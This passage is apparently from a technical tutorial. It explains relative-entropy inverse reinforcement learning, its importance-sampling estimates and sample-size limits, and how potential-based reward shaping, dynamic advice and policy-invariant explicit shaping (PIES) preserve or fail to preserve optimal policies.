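f̂ᵢ − Σ w(τ)fᵢ(τ) / Σ w(τ) − αᵢεᵢ

with both sums running over the N sampled trajectories. Every quantity in this formula is available. The feature counts come from the recorded attempts, and the action probabilities come from two policies that the engineer chose.

The environment still affects the estimate because its transition probabilities determine which trajectories are sampled. The samples must therefore come from the environment in which the demonstrator acted, or from a faithful simulator of it. If the person walked on a slippery floor and the simulator's floor is dry, the estimated reward will include the effect of this difference as if it were part of the person's preferences.

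### Choosing and scaling the features

Feature design is still mostly manual. Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the method to study why a good player places the ball where they do. Their features included how close the ball landed to the centre of each of nine regions of the table, its bounce angles, its speed, its distance from the opponent and whether the player won the rally. They decided against building features automatically from combinations of simpler ones because several combinations might measure the same thing and together dominate the result.

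The features also limit what the reward can express. In the doctoral thesis behind the shaping experiments, Suay (2016) recorded the agent's horizontal and vertical position in a maze. If those two coordinates are the only features, the reward is a tilted plane over the maze, which can draw the agent towards one corner but can't represent a detour around a wall.

Muelling and colleagues scaled their features to lie between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1 where direction mattered, which makes the optimisation much easier. Changing a distance feature from metres to centimetres makes the gradient for its weight 100 times larger and its best weight 100 times smaller, so a step size that worked in metres becomes 10,000 times too large.

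The tolerance depends on the scale as well. Boularias and colleagues give this formula for n demonstrations of length H:

εᵢ = √(−ln(1 − δ)/(2n)) × (1 − γᴴ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) × (max fᵢ − min fᵢ)

Here δ is a confidence level such as 0.95. They also describe δ as a bound on the probability of error, but under that definition requiring more certainty would shrink the tolerance, when it should increase it. The middle factor allows for a feature that could be active on every step. With ten demonstrations of 40 steps and γ = 0.99, a feature with values between 0 and 1 gets a tolerance of about 13.

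That is reasonable for hitting walls, which could happen on every step, but the agent reaches an exit at most once, so a tolerance of 13 would always set the exit's weight to 0. For such features it makes more sense to use the range of the whole count, which is 1 here. The tolerance is then 0.39 for ten demonstrations and 0.27 for twenty. If 18 of 20 demonstrations succeed and the baseline succeeds 10% of the time, a tolerance of 0.27 gives the exit a weight of 2.71, compared with 4.39 for exact matching. A tolerance of 0.1 at this confidence level would require about 150 demonstrations.

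### Making the trajectories the same length

The derivation assumes that every trajectory lasts H steps, but people take different numbers of steps to finish a maze. The ten maze demonstrations lasted between 328 and 353 steps, so Suay repeated the last observation of the shorter ones until all had the same length. For the video game *Super Mario Bros*, Suay instead cut every demonstration to 953 observations, the length of the shortest.

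Both treatments change the feature counts. The table below shows the exit count for a quick attempt and a slow one, with γ = 0.99 and a horizon of 100 steps.

| Treatment | Exit at t = 50 | Exit at t = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the exit once | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Repeat the exit state to the horizon | 23.9 | 3.9 |
| Cut after 60 steps | 0.61 | 0 |

Repeating the exit state changes what is measured from whether an attempt reached the exit to how long it spent there. The quick attempt then scores about six times as much as the slow one, up from 1.5 times. The engineer may want this, but the exit state also needs to be repeated in the sampled attempts, or the comparison between demonstrator and model is meaningless.

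Cutting demonstrations short is riskier when the goal comes at the end. A demonstration that reaches the exit after the cut looks like a failure, and nine of Suay's ten *Mario* demonstrations lost their endings. Suay also tried cutting demonstrations to 100 and 500 observations. Agents that used the resulting rewards for shaping collected less reward during training, although their final performance didn't differ significantly.

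Snoswell and colleagues offer a cleaner solution, developed for maximum-entropy IRL. They add an artificial state with a reward of 0, which the agent enters after finishing and never leaves. All features are 0 there, so padding with this state leaves the feature counts unchanged. In the relative-entropy estimator, the padding actions should have probability 1 under both policies, so that U_b/U_s doesn't change either. An engineer then doesn't need to store the padding, provided that all attempts have the same time limit.

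Under this scheme, a feature that equals 1 in every ordinary state measures how long the attempt lasted, so its weight becomes a penalty or bonus per step. If the engineer repeats the last state instead, the feature's total is the same for every attempt, so it has no effect.

The method doesn't require all trajectories to start in the same state, although Suay also states that they must. Boularias and colleagues used random starts in one of their experiments. But the starting states of the demonstrations and samples should come from the same distribution. If the person always began near the exit and the sampled attempts began anywhere, the exit weight would partly reflect the person's closer starting position.

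### Choosing the baseline and the sampling policy

The easiest choice is to use a uniformly random policy both as the baseline and to collect samples. The ratio U_b/U_s is then 1, so the importance weight is exp(θ·f(τ)).

When the sampling policy differs from the baseline, the estimate must include the ratio. Suppose reaching the exit depends on one choice of corridor, which the baseline gets right 10% of the time and the sampling policy 50% of the time. The ratio is 0.2 for trajectories that reach the exit and 1.8 for the others, and exact matching gives a weight of 4.39 as before. If a programmer omits the ratio, the fit treats the sampling policy as the baseline and the weight drops to 2.20, with no sign of the mistake in the output.

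Snoswell and colleagues point out that replacing U_b by 1 gives model-free maximum-entropy IRL. With a uniform sampling policy, this version gives long trajectories larger importance weights, because 1/U_s grows with every step, although Snoswell and colleagues warn that it may favour short ones. Either way, a few trajectories can dominate the estimate because of their length.

Suay describes Q as the distribution of the expert's own trajectories. Taken literally, this would make every reward weight 0 and the method useless for shaping.

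When the samples are recordings of people, nobody knows the action probabilities. Muelling and colleagues had this problem because they used other players' rallies in place of a sampling policy. They gave every recorded rally the same reference probability, so the reward describes how the expert differed from the recorded players. To test it, they left out one player at a time, fitted the reward to the rest and compared the left-out player's rallies with the expert's. Even without the feature for winning and losing, the expert's rallies scored higher than everyone else's. But the gap was 0.31 for a skilled club player and only 0.11 for one of the five beginners, so the reward was an imperfect measure of skill.

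### The algorithm

1. Compute the demonstrated counts f̂ᵢ and choose the tolerances εᵢ.
2. Run the sampling policy for N attempts, with the same starting conditions and time limit as the demonstrations. Record the probability of every action under both policies.
3. For each attempt, compute the feature counts fᵢ(τ) and the log ratio ln U_b(τ) − ln U_s(τ).
4. Set all reward weights θᵢ to 0.
5. For each attempt, add θ·f(τ) to the log ratio. Subtract the largest of these scores from all of them, then exponentiate to get the importance weights w(τ).
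6. Estimate the model's counts as Σ w(τ)fᵢ(τ) / Σ w(τ).
7. Move each reward weight a small step in the direction of its estimated slope. If a weight would cross 0, set it to 0. If it is already 0 and its count agrees to within the tolerance, leave it there.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 until the counts agree. For a weight of 0, the mismatch f̂ᵢ minus the model's count should be no larger than εᵢ in either direction. For a positive weight it should be almost exactly +εᵢ, and for a negative weight −εᵢ.
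9. Collect a fresh set of attempts and recompute the model's counts with the fitted weights. If they no longer agree with the demonstrated counts, the sample was too small.

The subtraction in step 5 prevents overflow. Standard double-precision arithmetic can't represent exp(710), and a long trajectory with large rewards can easily have a score above 710. Subtracting the same number from every score multiplies all the importance weights by the same factor, which cancels in step 6. Snoswell and colleagues recommend the equivalent trick for maximum-entropy IRL.

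Muelling and colleagues published pseudo-code that stops when the reward weights barely change between steps. That test can mislead if the step size shrinks over time, because the weights will then stop moving even if the counts don't agree. Checking the counts directly, as in step 8, avoids this problem.

The loop from step 5 to step 8 reuses the same samples, so each additional pass requires only arithmetic, without further interaction with the environment.

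### How much information the samples contain

Suppose that, as expected, 10 of 100 baseline attempts reach the exit and 90 don't. At θ = 4.39, each success has an importance weight of 81 and each failure has a weight of 1. The estimated success rate is therefore 810/(810 + 90), or 90%, which matches the demonstrator's.

Almost all of that estimate rests on ten attempts. The effective sample size measures the loss:

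ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 900² / (10 × 81² + 90) = 12.3

So the 100 attempts are worth about as much as 12 equally weighted ones, down from 100 before fitting, when θ = 0. The effective sample size falls as the fit moves away from the sampling policy, so it should be recalculated during the ascent.

The loss causes error in the estimated reward. A sample of 100 attempts will often contain seven or thirteen successes instead of ten. Seven would give the exit a weight of 4.78 and thirteen would give it 4.10, even though the demonstrator and the baseline are the same.

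The sampling policy that takes the right corridor half the time does much better. Its 100 attempts include about 50 successes with importance weights of 16.2 and 50 failures with weights of 1.8. The effective sample size is 61, and the fitted reward is unchanged.

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the effective sample size to the chi-square divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. As the sample grows, the number of attempts per effective attempt approaches 1 plus that divergence. This number is 8.1 in the exit example, so an engineer who wants an effective sample of 100 needs about 810 baseline attempts.

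### When no sample reaches the exit

Now suppose none of the 100 attempts reaches the exit. The estimated success rate is 0 for every value of the reward weight θ, because there is no successful attempt to give more importance to. With a demonstrated rate of 90% and a tolerance of 0.1, the estimated slope is always 0.9 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.8, so θ grows without limit. With steps of size 0.1, it reaches 80 after 1,000 steps and 160 after 2,000.

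A tolerance kept the weight finite when every demonstration succeeded, but here it can do so only if it is at least 0.9. In general, a finite solution exists only if some weighted average of the sampled trajectories' feature counts matches the demonstrated counts within the tolerances. Before fitting, an engineer can check that each feature's demonstrated count lies between its smallest and largest sampled counts, give or take the tolerance. Passing this check doesn't guarantee a finite solution, because the same weighted average has to match every feature.

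The effective sample size doesn't detect the problem because it is computed only from the sampled trajectories, so it can't account for the weight of those that are missing. All 100 failures have the same importance weight, so the formula gives 100, the maximum. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, similarly warn that the variance computed from the samples is an unreliable test of whether an estimate has converged.

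Samples often contain no successes in hard mazes. If a maze has ten junctions and one random attempt in 1,024 succeeds, a sample of 100 attempts has a 91% chance of containing no success. It takes about 3,070 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success, and if there were only one, the estimate would still depend on a single trajectory.

### Long tasks need better sampling policies

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, under fairly broad conditions, importance sampling needs roughly exp(D) samples, where D is the relative entropy from the sampling distribution to the distribution of interest. It usually fails with far fewer samples than this and usually succeeds with far more. In the exit example, D was 1.76 and exp(1.76) is about 6, so 100 attempts are enough for a rough but usable estimate.

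Relative entropy adds up over the steps of a task. Suppose the only feature is the number of correct turns in a maze, where a wrong turn wastes time but doesn't end the attempt. The demonstrator takes the correct turn 90% of the time, and the sampling policy does so 50% of the time. Each junction then adds 0.368 to the relative entropy, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

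| Junctions | Sampling policy's correct turns | exp(D) | Attempts per effective attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 50% | 40 | 141 |
| 50 | 50% | 98 million | 55 billion |
| 50 | 80% | 6 | 21 |

With 50 junctions, the demonstrator gets 45 turns right on average, while the best of 1,000 random attempts typically gets about 36. No reweighting of those attempts can produce an average of 45, so the reward weight again grows without limit. A sampling policy that chooses the right turn 80% of the time reduces the number of attempts needed from 98 million to a handful.

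The last two columns disagree because they respond differently to rare trajectories with huge weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that measures based on squared weights, such as the effective sample size, are very sensitive to these trajectories. Relative entropy averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens their influence. A low effective sample size is therefore a conservative warning, but a high one can be falsely reassuring, as the maze without successes shows.

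A behavioural clone of the demonstrator is an obvious candidate for a better sampling policy, since even a clumsy clone will reach the exit more often than a random policy. Mixing the clone with the baseline is safer, for instance by tossing a fair coin before each attempt to choose which policy to run. The probability of a trajectory under this mixture is D(τ) times the average of the two policies' products of action probabilities, so the transition probabilities still cancel. Because half the attempts come from the baseline, the ratio of baseline to sampling probability never exceeds 2. This ratio has no such limit when all the samples come from the clone, so if the clone almost never takes an action that the baseline takes often, the rare sample containing that action gets a very large importance weight.

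*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests approaching the target through intermediate distributions as an alternative to collecting more samples. For IRL, this could mean fitting a rough reward using random attempts, partially training a policy on that reward, collecting new attempts with the policy and fitting again. The baseline stays the same throughout, and the ratio U_b/U_s accounts for the changing sampling policy. Arora and Doshi describe a later method, guided cost learning, that builds this adaptive sampling into the fit.

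The drawback is that an agent has to train between fits, which relative-entropy IRL was meant to avoid. Some later methods do this training anyway and drop importance sampling. In *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024) alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy. They prove that the expected number of samples needed to make the expert optimal to within ε under the recovered reward grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Their bound for making the resulting policy ε-close to the expert's grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error multiplies it by sixteen. These guarantees require a generative model, meaning a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action, and a physical robot can't be sampled this way.

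### The 2011 experiments

Boularias and colleagues tested their method on a racetrack, a gridworld and a toy called ball-in-a-cup. On the racetrack they compared it with three alternatives:

- maximum-entropy IRL with a transition model learned from random attempts
- a version of maximum margin planning that trained a new agent by reinforcement learning at every step of the fit
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copied the expert's action from the closest demonstrated states

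The racetrack had 5,100 states, each combining a position with one of 25 velocities. The driver could speed up or slow down along either axis, or do nothing. Speed changes succeeded 90% of the time at low speed and 20% at high speed. The reward was 5 for crossing the finish line and −1 for leaving the track. The IRL methods received ten demonstrations of 40 steps, plus a varying number of trajectories sampled from a uniformly random policy. There were three features: one for the finish line, one for leaving the track and one that was always 1.

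Relative-entropy IRL and maximum-entropy IRL both recovered rewards close to the true one, and the resulting policies were nearly optimal. Relative-entropy IRL did as well as maximum-entropy IRL even though the latter was given a list of the possible next states and only had to learn how often actions succeeded. Maximum margin planning did worse because its repeated training needed many samples. The classifier reached optimal performance with 100 demonstrations, ten times as many as the IRL methods had.

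But the racetrack was an easy test of reward recovery, because the features could express the true reward exactly. The fit only had to find two useful weights, one for the finish line and one for being off the track. The result also provides little evidence about shaping, because a reward made of these weights is as sparse as the original and would give a learning agent no extra guidance on the way round the track.

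The gridworld was a better test of the model-free approach. It had 50 × 50 cells, with a reward of 1 in one corner and a penalty of 1 placed at random on about a third of the other cells. Moves failed 30% of the time, and attempts began in random cells. Again there were ten demonstrations, each 100 steps long. Boularias and colleagues compared their method only with maximum-entropy IRL and the classifier. Maximum-entropy IRL missed the goal reward, and its policies earned about 0 on average. They attribute this to the random starts, which spread the data too thinly to learn an accurate model. Their method recovered a reward similar to the true one with only ten random attempts.

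Ten attempts is a surprisingly small sample. A random policy is on any particular cell for roughly one step in 2,500, so ten attempts of 100 steps would include about 0.4 steps on the goal in total. Most sets of ten would contain no visit to the goal. If the goal had its own feature (the 2011 paper doesn't list the features for this task), that feature's weight would usually have grown until the optimiser stopped. An inflated goal weight can still produce a policy that heads for the goal and scores well, so a good score here doesn't show that the size of the weight was right.

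On both tasks, Boularias and colleagues computed the test policies with the true transition functions so that the quality of a reinforcement learning algorithm would not affect the comparison. This is a sensible way to isolate the quality of the reward, but it does not show how well an agent would do if it had to learn from the recovered reward by trial and error, as it would in any task that needs a model-free method.

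Ball-in-a-cup is closer to such a task. The player swings a cup to catch a ball hanging from it on a string, and the motion is hard to model accurately. Boularias and colleagues recorded 17 human movements with motion capture and used ten successful ones as demonstrations. They started with 29 features, including positions, velocities, their squares, the distance and angle between ball and cup, and whether the ball was in the cup. They then used ten overlapping time windows to expand these into 290 features, so that the reward could weight each feature differently at different moments of the swing.

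They tested the reward in simulation. Searching the whole space of movements was infeasible, so they started from the other seven recordings, altered slightly so that the ball missed the cup, and used policy search with the recovered reward to improve them. When the reward was fitted with 1,000 sampled trajectories, every resulting movement caught the ball. The figures are averages over three runs. Maximum margin planning needed more samples.

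A success rate of 100% is impressive for ten demonstrations and 290 features, but the search started from human movements that almost worked. Ten of the features, one for each time window, also recorded the event that defined success. Without a comparison to the same search rewarded only for a caught ball, we can't tell how much the other 280 features contributed.

None of the three experiments varied the baseline, the tolerance or the features, and the features were designed by hand for each task. The racetrack and gridworld experiments used random sampling, but the paper doesn't specify the sampling policy for ball-in-a-cup. The choice of policy would have mattered most in that experiment, because random accelerations of the cup would almost never catch the ball.

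## Turning a recovered reward into a shaping reward

The simplest way to shape learning with a recovered reward is to add it to the environment reward, but the behaviour that maximises the sum may not solve the task.

In the best-known example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a bicycle towards a goal and gave it an extra reward for making progress. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), the agent learned to ride in a loop instead, collecting the extra reward over and over. Suppose the agent gets 0.1 for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. A loop that goes ten metres closer and ten metres back then gives it 1 per lap. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1, an agent that keeps circling soon collects more than that. The red tiles in the maze cause the same problem.

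Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each metre the rider retreats would fix this, because the total reward for a full lap would then be zero. Potential-based shaping generalizes this fix.

### The shaping theorem

A potential Φ(s) assigns a number to each state, ideally a higher number to a more promising state. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

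Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding F to the environment reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, however good or bad the potential is. The proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards along a trajectory:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Arriving in s₁ contributes +γΦ(s₁), and leaving it contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens at every later state. After T steps only the two ends of the sum remain, which is why mathematicians say that it telescopes:

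γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to 0 as T grows. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The argument also works from any later state. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. With shaping, this value becomes

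Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted amount is the same for every action in the state, so the best action is still the best.

Using the red-tile score as a potential, instead of adding it directly, removes the incentive to pace. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.1 on red tiles and 0 elsewhere, stepping onto red earns 0.099. Each further step on red earns 0.099 − 0.1 = −0.001, and over an endless walk these discounted losses add up to −0.099. Pacing forever therefore earns a total of 0, compared with 10 if the score were added directly.

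Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that only potential-based shaping is safe in every possible environment. People often read this as saying that no other shaping is ever safe, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that someone who knows more about a particular environment may find other safe rewards for it.

The theorem doesn't promise faster learning, which depends on how good the potential is.

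### Why a value function is the ideal potential

The optimal value function V*(s) is the highest expected return available from state s. If Φ = V*, the shaped value of an action is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for every other. The agent can then choose well using only the immediate reward.

In a corridor with γ = 0.99 and an exit that gives a reward of 1, V* ten steps from the exit is 0.99⁹, or 0.914. With V* as the potential, a step towards the exit gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.99⁸ − 0.99⁹ = 0. Bumping into a wall and staying put gives −0.009, and a step backwards gives −0.018. Without shaping, the agent receives 0 for all three moves and can't tell them apart until it has found the exit and the reward has propagated back ten steps.

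Wiewiora (2003) showed that, for Q-learning with a table of values, shaping with Φ is equivalent to learning without shaping from a table whose entries start at Φ(s) instead of 0. The two learners behave identically if their rule for choosing actions depends only on the differences between values. Using V* as the potential is therefore like starting with the right value for every state.

V* is unknown until the task is solved, and a recovered reward is a much rougher substitute because it scores a single step and leaves out everything that follows. Even an accurate recovered reward can be useless as a potential. Suppose IRL works perfectly in the maze and assigns 4.39 to the exit and 0 to every other cell. This potential is flat everywhere except at the exit, so it gives the agent no guidance on the way there.

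A denser reward works better as a potential. In the maze that Suay and colleagues used, every step gives a reward of −1, so the value of a cell is roughly minus the number of steps left. A reward based only on the agent's coordinates can match this value fairly well in open space if it rises towards the exit, but not behind walls. Such a reward works as a potential only because it happens to resemble a value function.

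### Setting the potential to zero where an attempt ends

An attempt at a maze ends at some step T, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't shrink to 0. If this term differs between endings, it can change which ending is best. The table shows a maze with two exits, no discounting and a starting potential of 0.

| | Exit A | Exit B |
|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Potential of the exit | 0.1 | 0.5 |
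| Return with shaping | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Return with shaping, exit potentials set to 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Exit A is the better choice, but shaping makes B look better by 0.2. Setting the potential of both exits to 0 restores the correct order. The cells next to B can keep a high potential, because the agent loses that amount on its last step. Any value shared by both exits would also work without discounting, but with discounting the leftover term also depends on how long the attempt took, so 0 is the safe choice. Grześ (2017) analysed this condition and, as Bahrpeyma reports, showed that violating it changes the solution the learner converges to.

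The mistake is especially easy to make with a recovered reward, which is often highest at the goal. A program that multiplies features by weights in every state will give the goal a large potential unless it checks whether the attempt has ended. It should make the same check when an attempt runs out of time.

Suay and colleagues don't mention terminal potentials. Their maze had a single small goal area, so successful attempts ended with nearly the same potential, and the omission probably didn't favour any route. It could have mattered more in *Mario*, where an attempt can end either when the character dies or when it finishes the level.

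Setting terminal potentials to 0 can make the last step's reward negative, even when the agent reaches the exit. If the cell before the exit has a potential of 5 and the exit's reward is 1, the last step's reward is 1 − 5 = −4. The total over the attempt is still correct, but an agent that has only just found the exit receives a large penalty there. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) avoids this by passing the learned score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and multiplying the result by 0.9. In that paper, the goal's reward is 1, so the last step's reward is always at least 0.1.

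Their potential came from a model's judgements of images, but the same scaling also suits IRL. The size of a recovered reward depends on the baseline and the tolerance, and has no natural relation to the size of the environment reward. Suay and colleagues set the scale by hand, multiplying the shaping reward by 100 in the maze and by 1 in *Mario*.

Adding a constant to the potential can also affect learning. If γ = 0.99, adding 10 to every non-terminal potential lowers the reward by 0.1 on ordinary steps and by 10 on the last step. This lowers every policy's discounted return by the same amount, so the optimal policy stays the same. But Müller and Kudenko found in earlier work that such shifts measurably changed how well neural-network agents learned.

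### Static IRL shaping

Suay and colleagues use the recovered reward as a fixed potential in static IRL shaping:

Φ(s) = R_IRL(s)

Here R_IRL is the reward that relative-entropy IRL recovered, using features that depend only on the state. In the maze, the agent learns with Sarsa, an algorithm that updates its estimate Q(s, a) after every step, using the action a′ that it actually takes next. With shaping, the basic update is

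Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where R is the environment reward and α is the learning rate. The only change from ordinary Sarsa is the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The weights stay fixed during training, so the shaping theorem applies as long as terminal potentials are 0.

### Dynamic IRL shaping

The static version gives the agent only changes in the recovered reward from one state to the next. Dynamic IRL shaping aims to give the agent the recovered reward itself, in the form of a potential. Suay and colleagues built it on dynamic potential-based advice, Harutyunyan and colleagues' (2015) method for turning any reward-like advice into a potential.

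The agent learns a second table, Φ(s, a), alongside its ordinary Q. This potential depends on the action as well as the state. The agent updates it with Sarsa too, but uses the recovered reward R_IRL with its sign reversed:

δ = −R_IRL + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + βδ

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here β is the learning rate for the potential. In the exact method, F takes Φ(s′, a′) from the newly updated table and Φ(s, a) from the previous one.

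The sign is reversed so that F is positive for steps that the recovered reward favours. Once the potential has converged, the error δ is 0 on average, so F equals R_IRL on average. For example, if the recovered reward is 1 on every step and γ = 0.99, the potential converges to −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. The shaping reward is then −99 + 100 = 1, which equals the recovered reward.

Suay and colleagues state that this version, like static shaping, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They rely on the guarantee that Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed for dynamic advice, as long as the potential starts at 0.

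### The error in the guarantee

If the shaping reward converges to the recovered reward, the agent eventually learns from the sum of the environment reward and the recovered reward. This is the same direct addition that made the bicycle ride in circles. It can't preserve the optimal policy for every possible recovered reward, so the guarantee must contain an error.

Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the proof. Harutyunyan and colleagues had claimed that the shaped value of an action differs from its true value by Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the start of learning. If the initial potential is 0, the difference disappears and the agent can simply choose the action with the highest shaped value. But suppose the agent takes action a in state s at a later time t. The shaping rewards from then on telescope to

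γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(s, a) + γ²Φₜ₊₂(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) − γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + … = −Φₜ(s, a)

The shaped value is therefore Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at time t. The initial potential Φ₀ is correct only for the first action of training. Once the agent has learned anything, Φₜ is no longer 0 and usually differs between actions.

This agrees with the simpler argument about convergence. The converged potential is the negative of the total recovered reward that the agent expects to collect from that point on. Subtracting this potential from the true value therefore adds the expected recovered reward, so the agent ranks actions by the true and recovered rewards combined.

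For example, an agent can go left for an environment reward of 1.0 or right for 0.8, but going right also leads to 0.5 of recovered reward. The potentials converge to 0 for left and −0.5 for right. The shaped values are then 1.0 for left and 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 for right, so the agent goes right.

### Testing the method with misleading advice

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the failure in a grid of four cells. The agent could move in four directions and had up to 100 steps. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.3. They deliberately gave it bad advice, in the form of an extra reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

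An agent without shaping learned the shortest route, but the agent with dynamic advice did not, even after Behboudian and colleagues chose the best of several learning rates for it. They also raised the initial rate of random exploration from 0.1 to 0.3 and then to 0.5, in case the agent had settled on a route too early, but it still failed to find the optimal policy.

The bad advice can outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. Suppose the start and the goal are in opposite corners, and the agent is in a cell next to the goal. Entering the goal returns 1. Stepping back to the start earns 1 from the advice, and the agent can repeat the trip for a total of 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … = 1.10. An agent that maximises the combined reward will therefore go back and forth between the two cells and never reach the goal.

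Harutyunyan and colleagues had missed the problem because they tested only helpful advice. In a 20 × 20 grid with the goal at the bottom right, the advice was a reward of 1 for every move right or down. In cart-pole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart to balance a pole, it was a reward of 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole was leaning. Behboudian and colleagues repeated both tests and also found faster learning.

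Even the helpful grid advice could in principle favour the wrong behaviour. If the agent stays in place when it pushes against the right-hand wall, each push still earns 1, while reaching the goal earns 1 only once. The agent nevertheless learned to reach the goal, so a training run can end well even when the combined reward favours something else. The flaw removes the guarantee from dynamic IRL shaping, but the method can still work, and the agents that Suay and colleagues trained with it learned faster.

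### Changing potentials that depend only on the state

A potential can change during training without causing this problem if it doesn't depend on the action. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved this for shaping rewards of the form

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

From time t onwards, these rewards telescope to −Φₜ(s). This number changes with the potential, but at any moment it is the same for every action in the state. In the left-or-right example, a potential of −0.5 for the state as a whole gives shaped values of 1.5 for left and 1.3 for right. If the potential later falls to −3, the values become 4.0 and 3.8, so left is still ahead by 0.2.

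The cancellation works only if a state has the same potential when the agent leaves as when it arrived. This is easy to get wrong when fading out a hint. Suppose the hint's weight falls from 1 to 0.9 during an attempt, a room has a potential of 10, the corridor has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. If the program multiplies the whole shaping reward by the current weight, entering the room adds 10 and leaving it subtracts only 9, so the agent gains 1 without achieving anything. Bahrpeyma gives the correct form, γwₜ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₜΦ(s), which weights each potential separately. An engineer can also avoid the problem by changing the weight only between attempts.

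Replay buffers, which store old steps for the agent to learn from again, raise a related problem. If a program updates the potential of the state the agent reached but keeps the old potential of the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. If the program updates both, each stored step is valid static shaping under the current potential, but the agent's learning target shifts with every update. Müller and Kudenko recompute the stored shaping rewards whenever they retrain their potential, and claim that this preserves the optimal policies. Bahrpeyma leaves the claim unverified because the description doesn't make clear how they recompute the rewards. The most natural reading of Müller and Kudenko's algorithm is that it updates both potentials, which would avoid the mismatch but not the shifting target.

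A potential based only on the state also offers a way to give the recovered reward a longer view. The agent could learn the expected total of future recovered reward from each state, with the ordinary sign:

V_R(s) ← V_R(s) + β[R_IRL + γV_R(s′) − V_R(s)]

This variant would then use V_R as the potential and keep it at 0 in terminal states. If the recovered reward is concentrated at the exit, V_R gradually spreads it back along the route, where static IRL shaping gives no guidance. Suay and colleagues didn't test this variant, but Bahrpeyma describes related methods that use a value function as a changing potential. In one of them, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current estimate of its own environment return and report faster training on Atari games.

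Bahrpeyma is cautious about the guarantee for potentials that depend on what the agent has learned. The theorem then applies to a larger process that includes the agent's estimates, and its conclusion doesn't automatically carry over to the original task. The telescoping sum still prevents the agent from collecting shaping reward endlessly, but it doesn't guarantee stable learning when the potential and the agent's values keep changing together.

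### Adding the potential back

The corrected proof suggests an obvious repair for dynamic advice. Since the shaped value is too low by Φₜ(s, a), the agent can add the current potential back when it chooses an action:

choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a)

In the left-or-right example, this turns 1.0 and 1.3 back into 1.0 and 0.8. In the four-cell grid, the corrected agent found the shortest route despite the bad advice.

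But the correction also removed the benefit of good advice. When Behboudian and colleagues rewarded moves towards the goal instead, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. They attribute this to the delay between the potential the agent learned from and the potential it adds back.

The delay affects the agent's choices from the first step. Suppose both tables start at 0, the learning rate β is 0.5, and the agent takes an action that earns 1 from the advice and 0 from the environment. The potential of that action falls to −0.5, but Q stays at 0 because the shaping reward for the step was computed from potentials that were still 0. The agent now scores the recommended action at 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the untried actions at 0, so it avoids the recommended action.

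The correction makes the method policy-invariant, but it also slows the agent down, which leaves it with no practical use as a shaping method. The slowdown result comes from one tiny grid. On the larger grid and on cart-pole, the corrected method also did worse than the alternative that Behboudian and colleagues proposed.

### Biasing the choice of action instead

Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the environment reward alone. The agent learns Q from the environment reward only. It learns Φ from the advice exactly as before, but uses it only to choose actions:

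choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The potential is the negative of the expected future advice, so subtracting it favours actions that the advice recommends. After the single step in the example above, the recommended action scores 0 + 0.5 and the agent repeats it. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each attempt until it reaches 0, after which the agent acts on Q alone.

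At the start, the agent therefore ranks actions by environment reward plus advice, much as the flawed method does after convergence. But the advice never enters Q, and its influence ends at a fixed point in training. The agent must still explore enough after that point to correct its values, because Sarsa's early estimates reflect the biased behaviour.

In the four-cell grid, PIES found the optimal policy with bad advice and learned slightly faster with good advice. It also sped up learning on the 20 × 20 grid and on cart-pole, though Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES on those tasks only with good advice.

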